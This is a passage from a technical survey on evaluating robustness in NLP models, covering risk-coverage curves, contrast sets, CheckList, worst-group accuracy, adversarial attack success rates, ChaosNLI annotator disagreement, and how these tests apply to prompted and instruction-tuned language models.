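Selective prediction lets a model decline to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of examples it answers, and risk is its error rate on those examples. Model C has a risk of 0% at 50% coverage and 20% at full coverage. The area under the risk-coverage curve summarises performance across all thresholds, and a smaller area is better. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, risk would be the same at every coverage and the area would equal the model's overall error rate.

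*Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) compares the probability of the chosen label with more elaborate measures of confidence. One is Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the model up to 30 times with different parts of the network switched off and combines the results. Another is a calibrator, a second classifier that uses features such as the model's label probabilities and the lengths of the texts to predict whether the model is right. The table gives the areas for BERT, in per cent.

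| Training set | Measure of confidence | ID | OOD | Challenge sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Probability of the chosen label | 5.47 | 16.48 | 28.39 |
| MNLI | Monte Carlo dropout | 4.92 | 16.18 | 29.18 |
| MNLI | Calibrator | 5.16 | 14.16 | 29.57 |
| QQP | Probability of the chosen label | 2.00 | 31.72 | 60.90 |
| QQP | Monte Carlo dropout | 1.80 | 23.61 | 62.52 |
| QQP | Calibrator | 2.04 | 31.09 | 61.22 |

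The MNLI models were tested on HANS and three other challenge sets, and the QQP models on both parts of PAWS. No alternative clearly beat the plain probability in all three settings, and nearly all of the alternatives did worse than it on the challenge sets. Varshney and colleagues explain dropout's result by noting that it combines mostly wrong predictions.

The 60.90% for PAWS is close to what confidence scores unrelated to correctness would give. A model that labels every pair a paraphrase is wrong on 71.8% of PAWS-QQP and 55.8% of PAWS-Wiki, or 63.8% on average. BERT labels most pairs paraphrases and is apparently almost as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, so withholding its least confident answers would prevent few of these errors. Temperature scaling can't help because, with two labels, it changes the confidence values but not their order, which leaves the risk-coverage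 curve unchanged.

### Consistency on contrast sets

A contrast set is a group of nearly identical examples, some with different labels. Consistency is the share of these groups in which a model gets every example right. The complete groups of four in FEVER-Symmetric would suit this measure. A claim-only model, which always gets two of the four right, has 50% accuracy and 0% consistency. Flipping a coin also gives 50% accuracy, but 6.25% consistency. If a model got half of the groups entirely right and the others entirely wrong, both scores would be 50%.

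Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, 2020) had experts make small changes to test examples from ten datasets, none of them MNLI, QQP or FEVER. The closest to FEVER is PERSPECTRUM, where the task is to decide whether a statement supports or opposes a claim. RoBERTa scored 90.3% on the original PERSPECTRUM examples and 85.7% on the edited ones, with a consistency of 78.8%.

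In a test on film reviews, each edit reversed the reviewer's verdict. BERT scored 93.8% on the original reviews, 84.2% on the edited ones and 77.8% on consistency. Its error rates on the two sets, 6.2% and 15.8%, add up to almost exactly the 22.2% of groups on which it failed. If both sets cover the same reviews, BERT almost never got both versions wrong, so in nearly every failure it gave the same verdict before and after the edit.

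The edited examples were not much harder for people. Gardner and colleagues tested researchers who had not written the edits, and the researchers' scores fell by at most 3 points on three of four datasets and by 6.8 on the fourth. Consistency scores are hard to compare across datasets because a larger group of edited examples gives a model more chances to fail. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, has almost five edited examples per group, while PERSPECTRUM has one.

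Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with Flan-T5 11B, a version of T5 that had already been trained on data from all of these datasets. Its consistency was still well below its accuracy on the original examples. Consistency had improved greatly since 2020 on four datasets but remained low on all except the film reviews. Although failure on a contrast set is clear evidence of a problem, success shows only that the model handles the edits the experts chose.

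### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList in *Beyond Accuracy*. The method borrows from software testing and checks one ability at a time. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers, usually made from a template. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing a name that appears in both questions with another name. A directional expectation test makes a change that should affect the answer in a known way. For example, if one question is about the population of England and the other is changed to ask about Turkey, they can't be duplicates. The last two types can use unlabelled text, because they compare a model's predictions before and after the change.

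BERT and RoBERTa scored 91.1% and 91.3% on QQP, but they failed different tests:

| Test | Correct answer | BERT failures | RoBERTa failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" / "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?" | Not duplicates | 98.0% | 34.4% |
| "Is Jordan Perry an advisor?" / "Did Jordan Perry use to be an advisor?" | Not duplicates | 61.8% | 96.8% |
| "Does Anna love Benjamin?" / "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" | Duplicates | 65.8% | 98.6% |
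| "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" / "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" | Not duplicates | 97.4% | 100.0% |
| A typing error in one question | No change | 18.2% | 12.0% |
| A different name in one question only | Not duplicates | 35.1% | 30.1% |

The two rows on active and passive sentences are more informative together, because a single template can't show whether a model gives every pair the same answer or follows some other rule. A model that always gave the same answer would pass one test and fail the other, but RoBERTa failed nearly every pair in both. Its answers fit a rule based on the order of the names, which changes between the two questions about Anna and Benjamin and stays the same in those about Danielle and Alyssa.

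Gupta and colleagues ran 53 of these tests on 19 models fine-tuned on QQP. All 19 had an ordinary accuracy of about 89% or more, but their CheckList accuracy was lower, down to 51% for OPT 125M. Each model reached 95% accuracy on fewer than 45% of the tests, and no model exceeded 60% on seven of the tests, which covered five abilities. Larger models generally did better, with diminishing returns, but on several tests accuracy fell by 10% from one model size to the next. The tests are simple by design, so difficult language can't explain the failures. The average over the 53 tests still depends on which abilities the authors chose and how many tests they wrote for each.

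### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any of several groups defined in advance:

worst-group accuracy = min over g of acc(g)

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divided MNLI into six groups, by which of the three labels a pair has and by whether its hypothesis contains a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing"). Entailment with negation is the smallest group, with 1,521 of their 206,175 training pairs. A model that got every pair in this group wrong would lose less than one point of average accuracy.

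One study compared ordinary training of BERT with group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss.

| Training | Epochs | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 82.8% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO | 3 | 81.4% | 77.7% |
| Ordinary | 20 | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 20 | 82.0% | 66.4% |

The two group DRO models differ by less than a point in average accuracy but by 11 points in worst-group accuracy. After 20 epochs, the model gets at least 99% of the training pairs right in every group. This leaves group DRO almost no training errors to correct, so its advantage depends on stopping early.

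All these scores come from ID data, so worst-group accuracy can expose a shortcut without a challenge set, but it needs a large test set. With the same proportions, the standard MNLI development set would contain only about 72 entailment pairs with negation, and an accuracy of 66% on them would have a standard error of 5.6 points. Sagawa and colleagues pooled the training and development data and held out 30% for testing, which gives about 900 pairs in this group and a standard error of 1.6 points. The minimum of several noisy scores is also biased downwards, because it is likely to come from a group that scored low partly by chance.

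### Attack success rates

An adversarial attack takes an example that the model classifies correctly and edits it until the model's answer changes. The attack's success rate is usually the share of these examples for which it finds such an edit. This assumes that the edit doesn't change the correct label, but in natural language inference it often does, because replacing one word can turn an entailment into a contradiction.

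Suppose an attack changes a model's answer on 90 of 100 examples, but 40 of those 90 edits also change the correct label or make the text unreadable. Only the other 50 are real errors, so the success rate should be 50%. If a filter then catches 30 of these 50, the rate for the whole system is 20%.

Gupta and colleagues checked 100 edited examples by hand for each of two attacks on MNLI. TextFooler replaces important words with likely synonyms, and DeepWordBug changes individual characters. The human judge found 35% of the TextFooler examples and 17% of the DeepWordBug examples invalid, because they were incomprehensible or could reasonably have been given either of two labels. The figures were lower on AGNews, at 12% and 4%, because the task there is to classify news articles by topic, and losing a word usually doesn't change the topic.

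A stricter definition of success required that the model's answer change, the correct label stay the same, and a detector miss the attack. Under this definition, TextFooler's success rate against GPT-2 XL on MNLI fell from 94.9% to 6%. Much of this fall is likely due to the detector, which was trained on TextFooler's own edits, so the 6% does not apply to a model without one. GPT-4 decided whether the correct label had changed, and it disagreed with the human judge on a fifth of the valid TextFooler examples. If an edit also misled GPT-4, a successful attack would be wrongly counted as a change of label. An evaluation of the model alone should leave out the detector and report the share of invalid edits separately.

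### When annotators disagree

Accuracy compares a model's predictions with one label per example, but people do not always agree on that label. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, collected 100 new labels for each MNLI and SNLI development pair on which only three of the five original labels agreed. The resulting dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 1,599 pairs from MNLI. On 31.8% of them, the most common new label differs from the published one. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a woman wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The published label is entailment, but 93 of the 100 people chose neutral.

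Relabeling changed the labels of about 508 of the 9,815 pairs in the MNLI matched development set. A model that always gave the majority's answer would score at most 94.8% on the published labels. A model could score higher only by reproducing labels that most people reject. The real limit may be lower, because Nie and colleagues did not relabel the pairs with stronger original agreement.

The choice of labels also changes how models compare with people on the contested pairs. Nie and colleagues estimated human accuracy from a second group of 100 people, who labelled 200 of the pairs.

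| Contested MNLI pairs | Published labels | Majority of 100 new labels |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 59.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | 67.4% | 63.5% |
| Majority of the second group | 66% | 86% |

RoBERTa appears to match people on the published labels but is more than 20 points behind on the new ones. Even the two groups of 100 people disagreed on the majority label for 14% of the pairs. Some pairs have no single correct label. One describes a person gliding with a parachute, and 50 of the 100 people thought it followed that the person was "falling to safety".

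For such pairs, it makes more sense to compare a model's probabilities q with the shares p of people who chose each label. Nie and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon distance:

JSD = √( ½ · KL(p‖m) + ½ · KL(q‖m) ), with m = ½ · (p + q) and KL(p‖m) = Σ_i p_i · log( p_i / m_i )

If people are evenly split between entailment and neutral, a model that gives them 55% and 45% has a distance of 0.04, while one that gives them 98% and 2% has a distance of 0.42 (with natural logarithms). Both models choose entailment, so their accuracy is the same. On the contested MNLI pairs, the models' average distances ranged from 0.306 to 0.317, slightly worse than the 0.302 from giving each label a probability of one third. The second group of people had a distance of 0.07. Accuracy was a poor guide to distance, since RoBERTa-large had the highest accuracy but BERT-base had the smallest distance.

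ChaosNLI is still in use. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares models' probabilities with ChaosNLI's label shares, and *SHALA-LLM* (2026) uses the dataset to study training models with ambiguous labels.

### Choosing a measure

| Practical question | Measure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Can a user take the model's stated confidence at face value? | Calibration error | Only the probabilities from a labelled test |
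| Can the model pass its likely errors to a person? | Risk at the planned coverage | Only the probabilities from a labelled test |
| Does the model notice a small change that matters? | Consistency on contrast sets | 17 to 50 hours of expert work for 1,000 examples in most datasets |
| Does the model have a particular basic ability? | CheckList | About two hours for a first set of tests |
| Does a known shortcut harm a rare type of example? | Worst-group accuracy | A group label for every example and a large test set |
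| Can someone deliberately mislead the model? | Success rate with valid edits only | Many runs of the model for each example, and a person to check the edits |
| Is a disputed answer really an error? | Distance from human label shares | Up to about $5 per example for 100 labels |

The CheckList estimate comes from a study in which people with some experience of language processing tested a QQP model for two hours. Those given CheckList's templates and list of abilities wrote 13.5 tests on average and found about six significant faults, compared with 5.8 tests and about two faults for those without them. The cost of human labels is an upper estimate. Annotators for ChaosNLI were paid at most 50 cents for ten examples, which comes to about $8,000 for its 1,599 MNLI pairs. This excludes the work of screening annotators, about 40% of whom failed the entry test. It would be cheaper to collect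 extra labels only for the pairs on which the two models being compared disagree, since no other pair can change which model scores higher.

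## Using the tests on prompted and instruction-tuned models

Most of the scores so far come from models fine-tuned on MNLI, QQP or FEVER. A large language model can attempt the same tasks from a prompt that only describes the task (zero-shot) or that also contains a few solved examples (few-shot). Learning from these examples, known as in-context learning, does not change the model's weights. Prompting skips the first step of the standard recipe, fine-tuning, so there is no fine-tuning set to define what counts as "out-of-distribution".

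### Out of which distribution?

When there is no training set for the task, an evaluator has to specify which data the test set differs from, and the options depend on the model.

A base model has only learned to predict text. If its prompt contains a few MNLI pairs, those are the only labelled examples the evaluator has supplied, so HANS is OOD relative to the prompt. It would not be if the examples came from HANS. Mosbach and colleagues took their examples from MNLI or RTE and tested on HANS, which keeps the original shift. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) drew examples from a benchmark's development or training set, apparently the same one they were testing on. Testing on HANS that way would be closer to the experiments in which McCoy and colleagues added HANS pairs to the training data.

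An instruction-tuned model has had further training on many tasks phrased as instructions. If its developers publish the list of tasks, the evaluator can check which test sets still differ from the training data.

Outsiders cannot establish that HANS is OOD for models with undisclosed training data, such as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. HANS is still a challenge set, because that term describes how McCoy and colleagues built the pairs. A low score is informative because the model failed even though it may have seen the test, but a high score could come from general ability or from training on the same templates.

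### Benchmark data in instruction collections

Later work followed the example of two dataset collections. Wei, Bosma and colleagues built FLAN from 62 datasets in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). Webson, Raffel and colleagues trained a model called T0 in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021).

| Dataset | T0 | FLAN |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Not listed | In the inference group |
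| ANLI | Testing only | In the inference group |
| QQP | Training | In the paraphrase group |
| PAWS-Wiki | Training | In the paraphrase group |
| HANS, PAWS-QQP, FEVER | Not listed | Not among the datasets with reported results |

Wei and colleagues trained a separate FLAN model for each task group they tested, leaving that group out of the model's training data. Because inference and paraphrase tasks are similar, they also left out the paraphrase data when testing inference, and the inference data when testing paraphrase. Their MNLI scores therefore come from a model that had no instruction training on MNLI or PAWS, whereas a model tuned on all of FLAN's groups has been trained on both.

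Webson and colleagues kept the paraphrase data when they tested T0 on inference. They argue that entailment runs in one direction and paraphrase in two, and that in earlier work, training on QQP before RTE lowered accuracy on RTE. This defence is fair for ordinary inference tests but weaker for HANS. Training on PAWS can make a model sensitive to word order, which the HANS overlap pairs test, so if T0 did well on those pairs, PAWS could be the reason.

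Later collections train on more of these datasets. *The Flan Collection* (2023) merges earlier public collections and counts inference among its "held-in" tasks, the ones it trains on. According to the catalogue *Transformer models* (2023), Flan-T5's training data consist of four sets of tasks, two of which build on FLAN and T0. So MNLI, QQP, ANLI and PAWS-Wiki are all in-distribution for Flan-T5, and PAWS-QQP closely resembles its training data. HANS can still reveal a shortcut learned from MNLI, but the PAWS pairs in the training data are counterexamples to that shortcut. FEVER-Symmetric is OOD for T0. For any later model, the evaluator has to check the full task list for FEVER and VitaminC.

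### Checking for contamination

Contamination means that test examples appear in a model's training data. Researchers with access to the pre-training text can search it for runs of words from the test set, then compare accuracy on all examples with accuracy on the "clean" ones that have no match. Wei and colleagues searched for runs of roughly 13 words and found that only 14 of the 1,000 examples in the first round of ANLI were clean. FLAN got 57.1% of the clean examples right and 48.1% of the full set, but with only 14 clean examples, one answer changes the accuracy by about seven points.

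A match matters less if it covers only the premise, because a model can hardly memorise the answer to a pair without having seen the hypothesis. ANLI's premises come largely from Wikipedia, so they are bound to occur in web text. Webson and colleagues found matches for 337 of 1,000 ANLI premises but only 6 of 1,000 hypotheses. Matches were more common among RTE's hypotheses, at 5.2%, and were mostly short facts such as "Paris is the capital of France".

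Madaan and colleagues looked for runs of eight tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data of two of their own models. They flagged large parts of MNLI and SNLI but found no effect on accuracy. They flagged almost nothing in HANS, though I would not rely on that result.

Many HANS sentences, such as "The judge called the lawyer", are shorter than eight tokens. A match would therefore have to span both the premise and the hypothesis, so finding one depends on how the pair was formatted in the training text.

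Without a searchable copy of the training data, researchers can only check indirectly whether a model was trained on the test examples. Boglioni and colleagues tried two methods on OPT and OLMo2. Min-k%++ uses the tokens in a text to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities. These probabilities tend to be higher if the text was in the training data. The other method, from *Time Travel in LLMs*, gives the model the start of a test example and checks whether it reproduces the rest. Both were inconclusive in most cases. OLMo2's training data are public, but searching them proved harder than expected because most tools need an enormous index.

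HANS pairs are so regular that a model could assign them a high probability, or complete them correctly, even if they were not in its training data. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that the models had not memorised the tests outright. The scores support this, since a model that had memorised PAWS would not score 50% on it.

### Prompting and fine-tuning under equal conditions

Several studies before 2023 found that in-context learning generalises better than fine-tuning. Mosbach and colleagues point out that most of these studies compared a very large prompted model, such as GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, with a fine-tuned model of about 350 million parameters. Mosbach and colleagues instead tested both methods on the same OPT models with 16 examples. The table shows how many points higher fine-tuning scored than prompting on the overlap part of HANS, with checkpoints chosen by ID accuracy.

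| Prompted model | Fine-tuned model | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 2.7 billion | +3 | +1 |
| 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 |
| 13 billion | 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
| 30 billion | 30 billion | −2 | 0 |
| 30 billion | 350 million | −9 | −7 |

The last row reproduces the older finding, and the row above it shows that the advantage disappears when the models are the same size. The large gains in the middle rows are weak evidence for fine-tuning, because most of the prompted models were only about as accurate as always giving the same answer. Even at 30 billion parameters, only four of the ten prompts with MNLI examples led to good HANS accuracy. On QQP, both methods mostly failed to beat a constant answer on the ID data, so the PAWS-QQP comparison is uninformative.

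Gupta and colleagues prompted the base version of Mistral-7B, a stronger model from 2023. It scored below 70% on the ID inference sets, short of the 85% they required before stress-testing a model, and failed on most of the inference challenge sets. They consider the tests OOD for Mistral because its release information mentions no standard task collections in the instruction data, but this does not account for the pre-training data.

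### Whether the benchmarks still separate models

Madaan and colleagues tested six base models, from Mistral 7B to Llama 3.1 405B. Without examples in the prompt, the models did poorly on MNLI, SNLI, HANS and ANLI. A single example helped a lot, and the gains levelled off at around ten examples. Larger models beat smaller ones on all four benchmarks. The best models reached 80% to 90% on some of them but stayed below 70% on the third round of ANLI.

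So in 2024 these tests could still rank base models, but they were less suited to tracking one model through pre-training. Madaan and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, and its accuracy never rose above chance on HANS, MNLI or SNLI. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between accuracy and training time was 0.77 on MNLI but 0.57 on HANS, so HANS accuracy is less steady in pre-training too.

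The best models have little room to improve on MNLI. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the largest Llama model's MNLI errors and found some ambiguity in every one. The HANS labels are less open to dispute, so errors on HANS are easier to interpret.

These models are now old, so their few-shot scores from 2023 and 2024 don't show how a current model would score. More recent work still uses HANS. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, for example, uses it with Qwen3-235B. For models that reason in writing before they answer, the evaluator has to take the label from the final answer instead of comparing label probabilities, and needs a rule for answers that contain no clear label. In an early test of written reasoning, Gupta and colleagues prompted Flan-T5 to explain its steps, but its consistency did not improve on any of their contrast sets. Flan-T5 dates from 2022,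 however, well before developers trained models specifically to reason.

### Attestation bias

Prompted models can also have a shortcut that comes from their training text rather than from MNLI's crowd workers. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) found that models answer "entailment" more readily when the hypothesis is attested, meaning that the training text probably states it. To measure attestation, they asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown, without showing it the premise.

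They used Levy/Holt, a set of short statements about named people, places and things. In one pair, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas". They replaced the premise's verb phrase with a random one, giving "George Bush resided in Texas", so that the hypothesis no longer followed. GPT-3.5 still answered "entailment" for 41.3% of the attested hypotheses and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA-65B and 2.0 for PaLM-540B.

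By accident, 9.6% of the random premises did entail the hypothesis. If those cases were concentrated among the attested hypotheses, they could explain part of the gap. A second experiment avoids this problem by replacing the names without changing the label. The table gives recall, the percentage of true entailments that each model classified as entailments.

| Names in the pair | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
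|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4 | 92.3 | 76.2 |
| Placeholders such as "location X" | 66.9 | 75.7 | 50.8 |
| Rare real names | 63.8 | 66.5 | 58.7 |
| Common real names | 53.7 | 55.3 | 52.4 |

The names are irrelevant to the inference, yet recall fell in every case. For LLaMA and GPT-3.5, it fell most with common names. McKenna and colleagues conclude that models use names to retrieve memorised information.

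LLaMA and PaLM had no instruction tuning, so the bias must come from pre-training. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) also distinguishes attestation bias from the hypothesis-only shortcut, which comes from artefacts in labelled data. Removing "never" and "nothing" from a test set therefore does not reduce attestation bias. Prompting GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true did not reduce it either. The two rates became 39.0% and 17.6%, and the ratio stayed at 2.2.

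How much this lowers performance depends on the dataset. On a scale where random scores get 0% and a perfect ranking gets 100%, PaLM scored 79.1% on the Levy/Holt pairs where attestation agrees with the label and 31.5% where it disagrees. On RTE, the corresponding scores were 87.1% and 83.4%.

What a model remembers from training should have little effect on its HANS score, since no training text settles whether "the judge" called "the lawyer". FEVER-Symmetric scores are very sensitive to it, because a model that answers from memory can get the same score as one that relies on the phrase "did not". Replacing the real names with invented ones would distinguish the two models, because memory would no longer help and the phrasing would stay the same.

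### Prompt wording and label words

Wei and colleagues wrote up to ten prompt templates per dataset and reported FLAN's mean accuracy with its spread across templates.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 51.1 ± 6.2 | 60.8 ± 3.7 |
| SNLI | 43.0 ± 7.4 | 62.3 ± 2.4 |
| QQP | 72.1 ± 6.8 | 73.5 ± 2.9 |
| PAWS-Wiki | 61.5 ± 6.5 | 66.2 ± 0.9 |

Labelling every pair a non-paraphrase scores 55.8% on PAWS-Wiki, so the prompt's wording alone can determine whether the zero-shot model appears to have learned anything. Including examples in the prompt reduces the spread in scores across templates. Choosing the best template by its challenge score leaks information, just as choosing a checkpoint that way does. Webson and colleagues avoid this by reporting the median and interquartile range over all their prompts.

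The recorded answer also depends on which words the evaluator counts for each label. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30, "correct" 0.20 and "no" 0.40. An evaluator who compares only "yes" with "no" records a "no", although the two affirmative answers add up to 0.50. Wei and colleagues therefore list the permitted answers in the prompt.

A model's preference for one answer word can also look like a shortcut. If "yes" means entailment, a model that answers "yes" 70% of the time regardless of the sentences gets 70% of the HANS entailment pairs and 30% of the non-entailment pairs right, which resembles a mild overlap bias. If the question is instead whether the second sentence could be false when the first is true, "yes" means non-entailment and the two figures swap. Mosbach and colleagues describe an unusual mapping for QQP, with "Yes" for non-duplicates and "No" for duplicates.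 If their runs used it, the prompted models had to infer this reversed mapping from 16 examples, which may have contributed to their poor QQP results.

### A test that isolates the shortcut

To show that a prompted model relies on overlap, a test has to vary the overlap while keeping the prompt, the construction and the correct answer the same. Synonyms make this possible. With the premise "The doctor was helped by the lawyer", four hypotheses cover all the combinations:

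| | Follows | Does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| High overlap | "The lawyer helped the doctor" | "The doctor helped the lawyer" |
| Low overlap | "The attorney assisted the physician" | "The physician assisted the attorney" |

If e is the share of pairs that the model labels as entailment, then

overlap effect = e(high overlap, does not follow) − e(low overlap, does not follow)

A model that answers "yes" to 70% of every kind of pair has an effect of zero. One that accepts 60% of the high-overlap pairs and 20% of the low-overlap pairs in the right-hand column has an effect of 40 points. The left-hand column is a check on vocabulary, because a model that also rejects most of the low-overlap pairs where the hypothesis does follow may not connect "attorney" with "lawyer".

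The evaluator can use the same pairs to find where the shortcut comes from, by running them once with prompt examples in which high overlap always goes with entailment and once with examples spread evenly over the four combinations of overlap and label. An effect that appears only in the first run comes from the prompt, while one that persists with balanced examples, or with none, was already in the model. If the model's training data is undisclosed, the pairs should be new and unpublished, and each should be run under several wordings, with and without the label words swapped.
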